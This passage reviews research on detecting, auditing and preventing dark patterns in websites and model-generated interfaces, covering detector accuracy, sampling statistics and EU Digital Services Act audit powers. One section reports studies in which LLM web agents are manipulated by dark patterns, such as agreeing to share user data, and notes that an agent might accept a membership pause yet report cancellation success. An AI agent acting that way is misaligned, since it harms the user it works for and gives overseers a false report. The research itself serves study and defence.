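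Other detectors learn from labelled examples. In *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 2,356 short texts from shopping sites. Half were dark patterns from the 2019 crawl by Mathur's team, and half came from shops without any. The model found 95.7% of the dark patterns, and 98.1% of the texts it flagged were dark patterns. *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (2025) describes an image classifier that learned from screenshots of 194 web and mobile platforms and relies on visual features rather than text.

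The newest detectors give a general-purpose language model a screenshot or the page's code, along with definitions of dark patterns. DPGuard, the tool in *50 Shades*, uses an image classifier to discard screens that appear to have no dark patterns, then uses GPT-4o to name the pattern on the rest. Its successor, DPAgent (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*), uses one model to carry out tasks on a website and take screenshots, and another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check them for dark patterns.

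A language model can also judge a process it has gone through itself. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested a browser agent, which used GPT-5 to click and type on websites. The agent visited the sites of data brokers, which trade in personal data, and followed the steps for requesting a copy of one's data, but did not submit the request. It then reported which of eight dark patterns it had encountered. Two people had labelled 100 of these sites for comparison.

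### The best results so far

Most papers summarise accuracy as an F1 score. This combines sensitivity, which they call recall, with precision, the share of flagged items that really are dark patterns:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 does not count clean screens that the software correctly leaves unflagged, so the table shows sensitivity and specificity instead. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published precision and recall.

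| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIGuard | App and website screenshots | 71% | 59% |
| AidUI | App and website screenshots | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4o alone | App and website screenshots | 80% | 75% |
| DPGuard's image classifier | App and website screenshots | 88% | 87% |
| DPAgent | 418 screenshots from 40 websites | 94%* | 82% |
| DarkPatternDetector | 2,100 web pages | 88% | 91%* |
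| GPT-5 browser agent | 100 data-broker sites | 74% | 94%* |

The first four rows come from *50 Shades*. They allow only a rough comparison, because the published figures imply that the tools were not all tested on the same mix of screens. The last three rows come from separate tests.

DPAgent appears to be the best screenshot detector. On its test set of 418 screenshots, it had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPGuard and 0.43 for AidUI. It found 243 of the 282 individual patterns. But two-thirds of the items that counted towards the overall score were clean pages or disguised advertisements, and DPAgent was good at both. Its F1 score was lower for "false hierarchy" (0.64), which includes a bright button above a faint link, and for pre-ticked boxes (0.57), although the test had only eight of those.

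The DPAgent study also tested the detector on copies of the 233 clean screenshots, which an image generator had redrawn to look much the same. DPAgent judged only 42% of the copies clean, compared with 82% of the originals. The copies were pictures, not working pages coded by a model, so the result may not carry over to generated interfaces. But it does show that a detector's accuracy on ordinary websites can fall sharply on material that looks similar to a person. Nobody appears to have tested a detector on interfaces generated at runtime. A first test would be easy, because Chen and colleagues have released their generated shop components with the labels.

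DarkPatternDetector's F1 score of 0.895 looks better than DPAgent's, but Pandey tested no other tool on the pages, which were assembled for the preprint. The preprint's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since it reports a miss rate of about 9% but a recall of 0.88, which means the tool missed 12% of dark patterns. Half of the test pages contained a dark pattern. If only one page in ten did, the same tool would be right about only slightly more than half of the pages it flagged, so an auditor would have to correct the raw count of flagged pages.

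The preprint is more useful on how the tool fails. The tool follows a fixed script, so it misses manipulation that appears several clicks into a site. It also misses purely graphical tricks, flags some legitimate cookie banners, and can mistake a slow connection for a deliberate delay. These weaknesses follow from the tool's design, so they are believable whatever its true score.

Detectors also cover only some of the known dark patterns. Li and colleagues checked eight tools against their list of 68 types and found that together the tools could recognise 31. Four public datasets contained examples of only 30 types, which leaves little material for training a detector on the rest.

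### Patterns that a single screenshot cannot reveal

Some dark patterns, such as a faint decline button, are visible in a single screenshot. Obstruction often can't be seen that way, because it can come from the number of steps. A user who tries to cancel may have to get past four retention offers, each of which looks reasonable on its own. Other patterns depend on facts that appear nowhere on the site. For example, "Only two left" is useful information when true, so identifying it as a dark pattern requires knowing the actual stock.

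| Detector | Visible on one screen | Visible only across steps | Depends on outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout rules | Finds what the rules describe | Misses whatever lies beyond its scripted clicks | Cannot check |
| Text classifier | Finds wording, misses size and colour | Misses | Flags true and false claims alike |
| Image classifier | Finds familiar layouts | Misses | Cannot check |
| Language model with one screenshot | Finds most | Misses | Can call a claim suspicious but cannot check it |
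| Browser agent | Finds most | Finds some | Can revisit a countdown but cannot count stock |

The GPT-5 agent was better at recognising patterns visible on one screen than those that required checking several. It found every case in which something more prominent distracted from the user's task, with a few false alarms, but only 40.5% of cases of hidden information. The published rates imply that people found hidden information on 42 of 93 sites, while the agent found it on 17 of those and wrongly flagged three more. The missed information was often in a section that the agent never expanded or behind a link that did not look like one. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent also lost track of what it had read on earlier pages, which would make contradictions between pages hard to notice.

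The agent had an F1 score of 60.5% when given only definitions. Adding worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raised this to 80.7%, but that score may be too high because the researchers drew many of the examples from the same 100 sites.

The scores also leave out sites where the agent got stuck. The agent reported finishing 95% of the 100 processes, but by a stricter check it finished 87%, and 79% on 356 further sites. Crashes and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused about half of the failures. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent could not find a way to make the request. The researchers counted these as failures of the agent, although they acknowledge that some could be dark patterns. A site that hid its request form well enough would therefore be left out of the scores.

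A model can learn the wording of claims about stock and deadlines without learning which claims are false. Yada and colleagues found that the words leading their model to flag a text included "limited", "only" and "purchased". A browser agent could return to the page and catch a countdown that restarts, as Mathur's team did. But Yada and colleagues note that one such timer, which ran for six minutes, might have been holding one of a limited number of discounts for each visitor. Only the shop's records could show whether it was.

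### How far people agree

Researchers score a detector against screens that people have labelled, and those people often disagree. Sun and colleagues had two annotators label the same 20 sites separately. Their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After discussing their differences, they labelled 20 more sites and reached 0.74. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

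The annotators still disagreed on many cases, despite a kappa of 0.74. If each of them reported a pattern in 37% of judgements, the rate in the final labels, they would have agreed about 88% of the time. The GPT-5 agent matched the final labels in 86.7% of judgements, so on average it agreed with the labels nearly as often as two trained people agreed with each other. A detector that scored 97% on these sites would probably have learned how this team settled doubtful cases as well as how to recognise dark patterns.

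Chen and colleagues' annotators also disagreed so often in the first two rounds of labelling 1,080 shop components that the team reviewed the disputed components and rewrote several definitions. Agreement over all six rounds averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale that suits items with several labels. People who had not taken part in the team's discussions might still label the components differently.

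Some of the new rules also rely on information that the picture doesn't show. The team added a pattern called "no way back" for components that don't let users undo an action, such as a basket from which shoppers cannot remove anything. Since shoppers can usually leave with the browser's back button, the annotators counted a component only if the model had described it as a pop-up covering the page. A detector that looked only at the picture would have to guess whether the label applied.

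Researchers could report accuracy separately for cases on which annotators agreed from the start. Sun and colleagues suggest letting the agent mark borderline cases as uncertain, such as a site's demand for an identity document that might be a safeguard or a barrier. This suits how regulators would probably use such tools. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), an interview study with regulatory practitioners, describes the output of detectors as "indicators of possible" dark patterns, which leaves the decision to a person.

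### Agents that fall for dark patterns themselves

An agent that tests websites has to use the same buttons as a customer, and dark patterns can steer it too. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, on pages with one avoidable dark pattern each. On the 600 tasks built for the study, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks.

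Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower average of 41% for six agents on four purpose-built websites. The rate depends partly on whether the agent has to encounter the dark pattern. *Don't Click That* (2026) notes that an agent in its tests may never encounter the pattern if it goes straight to the right button, whereas *DECEPTICON* forces the encounter. The higher figures are therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary browsing.

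Both 2025 studies also found that more capable agents were more vulnerable. In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns succeeded against the smallest of four related models 38.5% of the time and against the largest 73.7%. Part of this difference may reflect competence. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in about half of its attempts it neither finished nor fell for the trick, and it may often have failed before reaching the dark pattern. But longer reasoning also sometimes made a model more susceptible. With little room to reason, one model dismissed a "SECURE IT NOW!" pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With more room, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign of quality and bought that air fryer.

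Recognising a dark pattern and resisting it are separate abilities. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 patterns and read the agents' stated reasons. All six avoided the false urgency and shaming in the tasks, usually without mentioning them and often because they took the first suitable option. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing data but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task. In *DECEPTICON*, one agent correctly called a question a deceptive double negative, then misread it and agreed to share the user's data.

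A tester therefore cannot infer from an agent's success that a page has no dark patterns, or from its failure that the page would mislead people. Agents and people differ most on social proof, which succeeded against GPT-5 in 89% of *DECEPTICON*'s tasks and against people in 18%. The rates for sneaking were much closer, at 63% and 55%. Results for agents also depend on the particular design. All six agents that Tang and colleagues studied avoided social proof in the one task that tested it.

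Agents are still useful for reaching and recording screens, at about $0.52 a site in Sun and colleagues' study. A person, or at least a separate model, should judge the recording. The tester should also check the outcome independently, because an agent told to cancel a membership might accept a three-month pause and report success, and only the billing record would show that the membership was still running.

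## How can an interface be audited if it never appears the same way twice?

A screenshot of a manipulative cancellation page generated by a model shows only what one member saw on one occasion. That can be enough for a consumer authority to find a misleading practice, since the Court of Justice held in *UPC* that one wrong answer to one customer was such a practice. But the screenshot does not show whether the system generates manipulative pages for one member in 10,000 or for half of the members over 70, and a page without manipulation on the next visit would be consistent with either.

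An auditor has to estimate how often a system shows dark patterns, and to whom. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a runtime-generated interface. The available methods come from statistics and from audits of A/B tests, advertisements and social media feeds.

### How many screens does an auditor need?

Suppose an auditor examines *n* independent screens and finds no dark pattern. If the system's true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large samples it is close to a simple fraction:

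upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor finds no manipulation in 100 randomly sampled screens, they can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 screens, because at that rate the chance of finding no manipulation in any of them is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At a service with 100,000 cancellations a year, a rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 manipulative pages.

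A low overall rate of manipulation can also hide frequent manipulation of a small group. Suppose a system targets 1% of users, and half of the screens it shows them are manipulative. The overall rate is then 0.5%, and a sample of 300 screens from randomly chosen users would contain no manipulative screens about 22% of the time (0.995^300). A sample of ten screens from different people in the targeted group would contain none only about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10).

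This advantage comes from knowing which group to check. If the auditor knew only that the system might be targeting one of 100 equally large groups, taking ten screens from each would require 1,000 screens, and a random sample of that size would miss the problem only 0.7% of the time. Complaints could narrow the search, as could the operator's predictions of which customers are likely to leave. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest platforms, lets auditors either sample from the different groups that personalisation creates or state and justify their margin of error.

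These calculations assume that the screens are independent, but screens shown to the same person tend to be alike because the system has the same data about that person each time. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where *m* is the number of screens per person and ρ is the correlation between them:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If an auditor collects 20 screens from each test persona (an artificial account with chosen traits) and screens from the same persona have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. Each persona's 20 screens then count for about three independent ones, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes roughly 2,000 screens from 101 personas. Collecting more screens from each persona hardly helps, because even thousands would count for at most 3.3 independent ones. The auditor needs more personas, although setting up an account usually costs more than loading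 a page. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure the actual value in a pilot.

Nobody is likely to label thousands of screens by hand, so the auditor will probably use a detector and must correct for its mistakes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector catches 88% of manipulative screens (a sensitivity of 0.88) and wrongly flags 7% of clean ones (a specificity of 0.93). If it flags 10% of all screens, the true share of manipulative screens is about (0.10 − 0.07) ÷ (0.88 − 0.07), or 3.7%. About two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, because nearly all the screens are clean.

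The corrected figure depends heavily on the detector's specificity and the number of screens checked. If the specificity were 0.91, the same 10% flag rate would imply a true rate of only 1.3%. With only 300 screens, sampling error alone would mean the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. The auditor also has to measure the detector's accuracy on the system's own screens, since DPAgent passed far fewer clean pages once an image generator had redrawn them. Human reviewers can remove false alarms from the flagged screens, but they won't see the 12% of dark patterns that the detector missed. To allow for those, the auditor would need 339 clean screens instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%.

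### Test personas that differ in one trait

An outside auditor cannot draw a random sample of a company's customers, but can create accounts and compare the interfaces each one receives. To find out whether a system responds to age, the auditor needs pairs of accounts that are used in the same way and differ only in their displayed age.

Suppose an auditor takes 40 such pairs of accounts through a cancellation, tossing a coin to decide which account in each pair is 70 years old and which is 30. In 30 pairs, both accounts get the same kind of page. In the other ten, only one account gets an obstructive page, and in nine of those ten it is the older one. If age made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the system responds to age.

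Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did something similar on the social network X. For 24 days from the US election of November 2024, a language model operated 1,120 accounts, reading posts and deciding whether to like them, follow their authors, open the replies or move on. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. They gave each persona 80 accounts, randomly divided between a baseline and three versions that changed the age, gender or location visible to X. The model's instructions stayed the same in every version, so the difference between versions measured X's response to the visible trait:

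effect of a trait = average outcome with the trait changed − average outcome at baseline

The outcomes included how much toxic and political content X recommended. Changing a trait had little effect on average across all personas. But significant effects within individual personas appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and the same change could increase a kind of content for one persona and reduce it for another.

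A generated interface could hide discrimination in the same way. If a displayed age of 70 made obstructive pages more common for people who hesitate and less common for people who click quickly, the average might not change. Checking each persona separately could reveal the effect, but it also produces false alarms. With 14 personas and three traits, there are 42 comparisons for each outcome, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant by chance. An auditor should repeat any striking result with new accounts before publishing it.

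Auditors also have to decide what to compare, which is difficult when every screen is different. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, avoided this problem in a study of Google's advertisements. Their tool, AdFisher, randomly split automated browsers into two groups and gave each group a different history or different settings. It then trained a classifier to tell from the advertisements which group a browser belonged to, and tested it on data it had not seen. If the classifier was right more often than chance would explain, the difference in history or settings had changed the advertisements. The same method could detect a faint link or an extra step in a generated interface without the auditor having to guess in advance what to look for.

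In one AdFisher experiment, browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received advertisements for a rehabilitation clinic, but Google's page showing users what it had inferred about them did not change. In another experiment, browsers with the gender set to female saw fewer advertisements for a coaching service that promised large salaries. The first result suggests that an auditor should not rely on a company's own summary of how it personalises its pages.

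Because advertisements change over time, Datta and colleagues compared only browsers that ran simultaneously. An audit of a page generator would need the same precaution, or a model update could be mistaken for an effect of age. The method can show that a trait has an effect but cannot prove that a trait has none. It also could not establish whether Google or an advertiser was responsible, and an outside audit of a generated checkout would have the same difficulty telling whether the merchant, the assistant's provider or the model's developer was responsible.

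A test persona is useful only if the system classifies it as intended. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that having accounts passively watch many left-leaning or right-leaning videos was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations political. The researchers then changed how they trained the accounts, using channels matched by type and number of followers, and checked about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had picked up the intended leaning. Without such a check, an auditor of a cancellation page might conclude that a system treats hesitant people fairly when the system had never classified the persona as hesitant.

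Test personas can also fail to finish the process. Sun and colleagues' agent failed to finish on 21% of the unlabelled data-broker sites. On 48.6% of the sites where it finished, it reported barriers such as a demand for a government identity document. The overall rate would be about 38% if none of the unfinished sites had such barriers, and about 59% if all of them did. An audit report should give this range, since customers may well be unable to finish a process that a test persona could not.

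A large audit of A/B tests needed no personas because the companies had unintentionally published their experiments. Reisman explains in *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* that the testing service Optimizely sent the full rules of each experiment to every visitor's browser. In a January 2016 crawl of the 100,000 most popular sites, Reisman found 3,306 that used the service, with about 51,471 experiments between them. The code included the companies' names for their audiences. A networking software firm grouped visitors from eight countries under the label "Countries that are Likely to Pay". A fitness company had a list of internet addresses whose users had spent more than $1,000, and tested whether to show them a "learn more" or a "buy now" button.

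A page generator would probably not leave a record of page versions and audience labels in the browser. An operator can choose the page on its own servers and send only the result. There is also no list of versions, because the model writes each one on demand. The audience labels may not exist either, if the system learns whom to target without naming the group.

### Measuring what happens to users

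Counting dark patterns does not measure how many people failed to cancel. To measure that, an operator, or an auditor with its cooperation, can show a fixed, plain cancellation page to some randomly chosen members and a generated one to the rest, then compare how many in each group fail to cancel. This works even if every generated page is different, because the test compares the two systems rather than individual screens.

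Suppose a trial tested the targeted policy from the earlier example, which raised the share of members who failed to cancel from 4% to 5.1%. With 10,000 members in each group, about 400 would fail with the plain page and 512 with the generated ones, a difference nearly four times its standard error. With 1,000 in each group, about 40 and 51 would fail, a difference that could easily be chance. A large service could therefore detect the policy without knowing whom it targeted, but a small one would have too few members to do so.

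Not everyone who opens a cancellation page is determined to leave, and a generated page might keep more members because it offers them a cheaper plan that they want. To help distinguish this from obstruction, auditors can check how many of the people who stayed return within a month to cancel or ask for a refund. If many do, the page probably did not change their minds. Complaints provide similar but less complete evidence.

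Test personas remove the uncertainty about what users want, because the auditor gives them the goal of cancelling. If a persona leaves with its subscription still running, the page fails the test. But a software agent's failure rate is a poor estimate of a customer's. An auditor could instead give paid volunteers real subscriptions, offer them a bonus for cancelling, and check the billing records afterwards. The volunteers would have a known goal and ordinary human weaknesses, though the bonus might make them try harder than most customers do.

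### What different levels of access reveal

An audit of such an interface depends largely on how much of the system the auditor can inspect. The EU's Digital Services Act provides most of the relevant powers, but they apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Access | What it can show | What it misses | Legal basis under the Digital Services Act |
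|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Screens shown to the auditor's own accounts | Most of what real customers see, and the reasons for it | None needed to open an account; Article 40(12) covers public data |
| Data donated by users | Screens shown to real people | People who do not volunteer | None; depends on users' consent |
| Stored screens and prompts | Rates for all users and for particular groups | Anything the operator did not keep | Articles 37, 40 and 72; Article 34 for risk-assessment documents |
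| Replay | What the same person would have seen if one input had been different | Models and data that no longer exist | Article 37 for test environments; possibly Article 72 |

Outside testing is the most independent method, but an operator could recognise the auditor's accounts by their payment cards or network addresses and show them pages without manipulative design. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act adds little, because it gives researchers access only to publicly accessible data, which doesn't include a page generated for a single user.

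Platforms can give researchers poor access even to public data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram had recommended to two test accounts, then looked for them using the companies' official research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to 83% of the accompanying data. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 items of information and the research tool provided 100. An auditor who relied on a company's tool for generated screens would similarly need to compare its data with independently captured screens.

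Data donated by customers shows what they actually receive. *ManipulationDetect* (Mills, Mills and Sunstein, 2025) describes a browser plug-in that highlights and records possibly manipulative designs while a person browses. The timing matters because a generated page may not exist a minute later. In a study of targeted advertising, *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to observe paid participants for a week, then swap the advertisements they saw in the second week. An auditor could swap cancellation pages in the same way and test whether people cancel more easily when they get a plain one.

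The customers who are easiest to obstruct are probably among the least likely to donate data, so donated data may underrepresent them. But if volunteers and test personas see dark patterns at very different rates, the operator may be treating test accounts differently.

Stored records let an auditor draw a random sample of everything a system showed. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples of posts taken before a platform moderates them from samples taken afterwards. Similarly, when a system generates several drafts and shows the best one, an auditor can sample the drafts to learn what the model tends to produce, or the displayed pages to learn what users see. If 5% of the drafts but 40% of the displayed pages have a faint exit link, the selection rule is favouring drafts with faint exit links.

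Several articles of the Act can give access to such records:

- **Article 34** requires platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. It does not clearly require them to keep the screens themselves.
- **Article 37** requires a yearly independent audit. The platform hires the auditor but may not influence the methods, and must provide the necessary data, including personal data, and access to staff and test environments.
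- **Article 40** allows regulators to request the data they need to check compliance, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* sets out. It also gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying risks to society.
- **Article 72** allows the Commission to order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, with explanations, and to order it to retain documents. Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025) reproduces the text.

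Approved researchers have been able to request previously unavailable data since 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). Their research must concern risks to society as a whole, but the Digital Services Act includes consumer protection among the rights at stake, so a study of generated cancellation pages could qualify.

These rules apply to Google Search, which now generates interfaces, because of its size, but not to an ordinary subscription service, even one that generates every page it shows. The Act's main rule on dark patterns also does not apply where consumer law does, so a yearly audit might cover a platform's own cancellation page only through its assessment of wider risks. For smaller companies, authorities have to rely on other powers. A 2017 EU regulation on consumer enforcement, for example, lets national authorities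 demand documents and make undercover test purchases in cross-border cases.

### Replaying a page

Stored screens show that a member received an obstructive page, but not why. Replay can help explain it. The auditor generates the page many times using the same model version and inputs, then changes one input and generates it many times again. Repetition is necessary because a model can produce different pages from identical inputs.

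Suppose the faint exit link appears in 46 of 100 replays with a member's real data. The auditor then replaces the system's prediction that she is likely to leave with the average prediction, and the link appears in only four of 100. Because nothing else changed, the prediction caused the difference. The auditor could also remove the operator's retention instruction to test whether the link appears just as often without it. This would help to distinguish the copied page from the optimised one and give an authority evidence of what the operator could have known.

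To replay a generated interface, the operator would have to save the prompt, the model version and its settings, the instructions, the user's data, any search results, the component catalogue, and the rule that chose between drafts. With A2UI, the auditor would also need the right version of the app, because the app draws the components. If a process has several steps, the operator would also have to save the member's clicks, because each page may depend on the previous ones.

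The rules for Article 37 audits are well suited to replay, in which an auditor reproduces a generated page from saved inputs. They let auditors use test environments and simulated conditions, and test live systems by collecting data from them or trying to make them fail. But the European Commission wrote the rules in 2023 for platforms in general, and they do not specify which inputs a company must save for replay.

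### What privacy and model updates prevent

A complete record of generated pages would document people's lives in detail, and could include names, payments, hesitations, and the system's inferences about who is lonely or short of money. Under the GDPR, companies may not keep personal data for longer than they need it. Regulators who obtain data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act must take account of users' privacy. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, approved researchers may request only data that is limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to their research.

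Removing personal details solves only part of the problem. An auditor can still recognise a faint exit link when the member's name is blacked out, but cannot reproduce the page without the data the system used to generate it.

Random sampling is a partial solution. If a service generates a million cancellation pages a year and keeps a random 1% of them, an auditor has 10,000 pages, enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. A targeted group that received 1% of the pages would still contribute about 100. But if a member complained, there would be only a 1% chance that the service had kept her page. The service could reduce this problem by keeping every full record for a few weeks and the random sample for longer, although someone who notices an unwanted charge months later would probably still find no record.

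Model updates can make replay impossible. If an operator rents its model, the developer may withdraw the version that produced a page, leaving the operator unable to run it again. A system that learns from live behaviour may stay in one state for only a few hours. An order under Article 72 to retain documents could preserve future records but could not recover a model that nobody had saved.

Model updates also limit what an auditor can conclude from a sample. If an auditor collects 299 screens over ten weeks and the operator changes the model every week, the auditor has only about 30 screens per version. Finding no manipulative design in 30 screens rules out rates above roughly 10%, compared with 1% for 299 screens from a single version. The auditor can combine the weeks to estimate an average for the period, but that average is weak evidence about next week's model.

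A check done before release can go out of date. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators test whether required interface features are present and work. They also warn that developers might remove these features because of convenience, market pressure or A/B testing. A generated interface could lose a feature without any developer removing it, so evaluators would have to keep sampling interfaces after release.

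### Scoring how bad the patterns are

A default rate counts a shaming refusal button and a hidden subscription equally. Lin proposes to correct this with a Deception Severity Index, modelled on the scores that security experts give to software vulnerabilities. Reviewers would assign each dark pattern to a tier and multiply the number of patterns in the tier, *f*, by its weight, *s*:

index = Σ (*f* × *s*)

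| Tier | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | Cancelling is as easy as joining | 0 |
| 1, medium | Nagging pop-ups, confirmshaming | 1 |
| 2, high | Obstruction, hidden terms, forced registration | 3 |
| 3, critical | Unannounced paid renewals, goods slipped into a basket, privacy violations | 5 |

Lin plans to use the index to rank the tools in the proposed audit of 600 designs, but has not yet published results. Grading severity is sensible, because a tool that often produces mild patterns may be less dangerous than one that occasionally charges people without consent. But the total depends heavily on the weights. A tool that produces 40 shaming buttons scores 40, and a tool that produces six hidden subscriptions scores 30, so the first ranks as worse. If hidden subscriptions had a weight of 10 instead of 5, the second tool would score 60 and the order would reverse. Lin gives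 no evidence for treating a critical pattern as exactly five times as bad as a medium one.

The tiers also classify designs by type, not by measured effect. A mild design like the one Luguri and Strahilevitz tested could, if it works on thousands of people, do more total harm than a critical pattern that most of them notice and undo. The index is a sum, so it grows with the number of screens and can compare tools only if each produced the same number of designs for the same tasks. An auditor of live systems would have to divide it by the number of screens.

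Even then, the index would not show who saw the patterns. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 members who want to cancel are susceptible. If the system shows 200 obstructive pages with a weight of 3 each, the score is 600 no matter who sees them. If the 200 susceptible members see them, about 112 people who would have cancelled with a clear page fail to do so. If 200 members chosen at random see them, that number is about 14, one-eighth as many. An auditor could avoid this problem by publishing the rate for each tier separately for each group of users, alongside the number of people who tried to cancel and could not.

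## How can manipulative design be prevented before the user sees it?

Audits find manipulative pages after people have used them, but operators can act before a page appears. They can instruct the model to avoid manipulative design, restrict what it may draw, change how they measure a design's success, or check each screen before display. Users can also run their own software that warns them or redraws the page. Researchers have tested several of these methods in small experiments, but not against manipulation on screens that a model generated for live users.

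### Telling the model not to manipulate

After their audit of 1,080 shop components, Chen and colleagues tested three sets of instructions meant to prevent dark patterns. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest and highest rates of dark patterns in the audit, generated 216 new components of six types, from deal banners to search panels. The shortest instruction told the model to "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns". Another gave six rules against deception, such as not making an interaction harder than necessary. The longest gave twelve rules based on human values, including informed consent, protection of users' economic interests and helping users feel calm.

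| Instructions | Components with a dark pattern (of 72) | Gemini (of 36) | DeepSeek (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interests mentioned (from the audit) | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| Usability rules (from the audit) | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deception | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| Six rules describing deception | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Twelve rules on human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the experiment was small for an effect of this size. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54.2% to 38.9% would take about 165 components per set of instructions. Under the human-values rules, Gemini's count halved while DeepSeek's did not change. A drop like Gemini's would rarely happen by chance on its own, but it was the most striking of several comparisons. An operator who switches models therefore cannot assume that the same instructions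 will still work.

Even Gemini's improvement may come partly from changes in its explanations, which the annotators used to label the designs. A model told to keep users calm may still use a red button but stop writing that it creates urgency. But some of the changes were visible to shoppers. In one case, the rule on informed consent led a model to label a product button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now".

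The experiment did not include cancellation forms. It also did not combine protective rules with sales goals, though a real operator's prompt would probably contain both. In the audit, sales goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, about as much as the best protective rules lowered it in this experiment.

Instructions cost almost nothing and add no noticeable delay, but anyone who can edit the prompt can delete them. Chen and colleagues suggest that model developers build the values in these instructions into their models by default and warn people when they generate a high-risk component. No developer is there to read the warning at runtime, but the system could respond to it by showing a screen that people designed instead.

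### Restricting what the model may draw

An operator can have people design and test the pages for cancelling, paying and giving consent, and allow the model only to open them. Feng and colleagues point to precedents for legally required interface elements, such as one-click unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails and privacy controls in Europe and California. They recommend that regulators start with the features that companies have least reason to provide voluntarily. An easy way to cancel seems to be one of these.

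People can still put dark patterns in a fixed page, as they did in Amazon's "Iliad" cancellation process, but an inspector can examine that one page instead of sampling hundreds of generated ones. The model may still control how users reach the page, and could bury the link or put offers in front of it. To prevent this, the app could display a permanent "Cancel membership" button outside the area the model controls.

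The drawback of a fixed page is that it does not adapt to people who need something different. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to rewrite shopping pages for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. In a test with 15 screen-reader users, the median task time fell from about 130 seconds on the original site to about 25 on the rewritten one.

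Ryskeldiev proposes that designers write policies instead of layouts. A policy lists what the model must preserve (such as the price), what it may rearrange, which changes need the user's approval, and what happens if generation fails. For a cancellation page, the policy could keep the options, wording and number of steps fixed, and let the model adjust text size and reading order.

Such policies have to be specific. In the screen-reader project, a rewritten page had to be at least 90% similar in meaning to the original, and the average was 96.3%, but the model once dropped a link to an extended warranty. A single link makes up very little of a page's text, so a cancellation page could lose its exit link and still pass a similarity test. The developers began restoring product links, and a list of elements that must be kept would protect an exit link in the same way.

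A component catalogue restricts the model less than a fixed page does. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) calls this approach "bounded generation", and *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes it as verifiable and auditable, but limited by what the catalogue contains. *ABRA* (2026) says that richer interactions often need extra components or program logic, so developers may loosen the restriction over time. *Macaron-V1* describes an alternative in which the model uses approved components for simple tasks and writes its own code when a task requires more.

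A model can also assemble an unacceptable interface from approved components. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about brand style, where a model can combine permitted components in a way that doesn't fit the rest of an app. A combination of approved components can also be manipulative, for example if users must go through a long series of approved cards before they reach the exit.

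Software can test for some of these combinations. For example, if an operator's rule is that leaving may take no more steps than joining, and joining took three, the software can check that leaving takes three or fewer.

| What the cancellation page does | Does the step rule catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts four offers before the exit | Yes | A limit on offers |
| Requires a phone call | Only if it counts steps outside the app | A rule that people can leave the way they joined |
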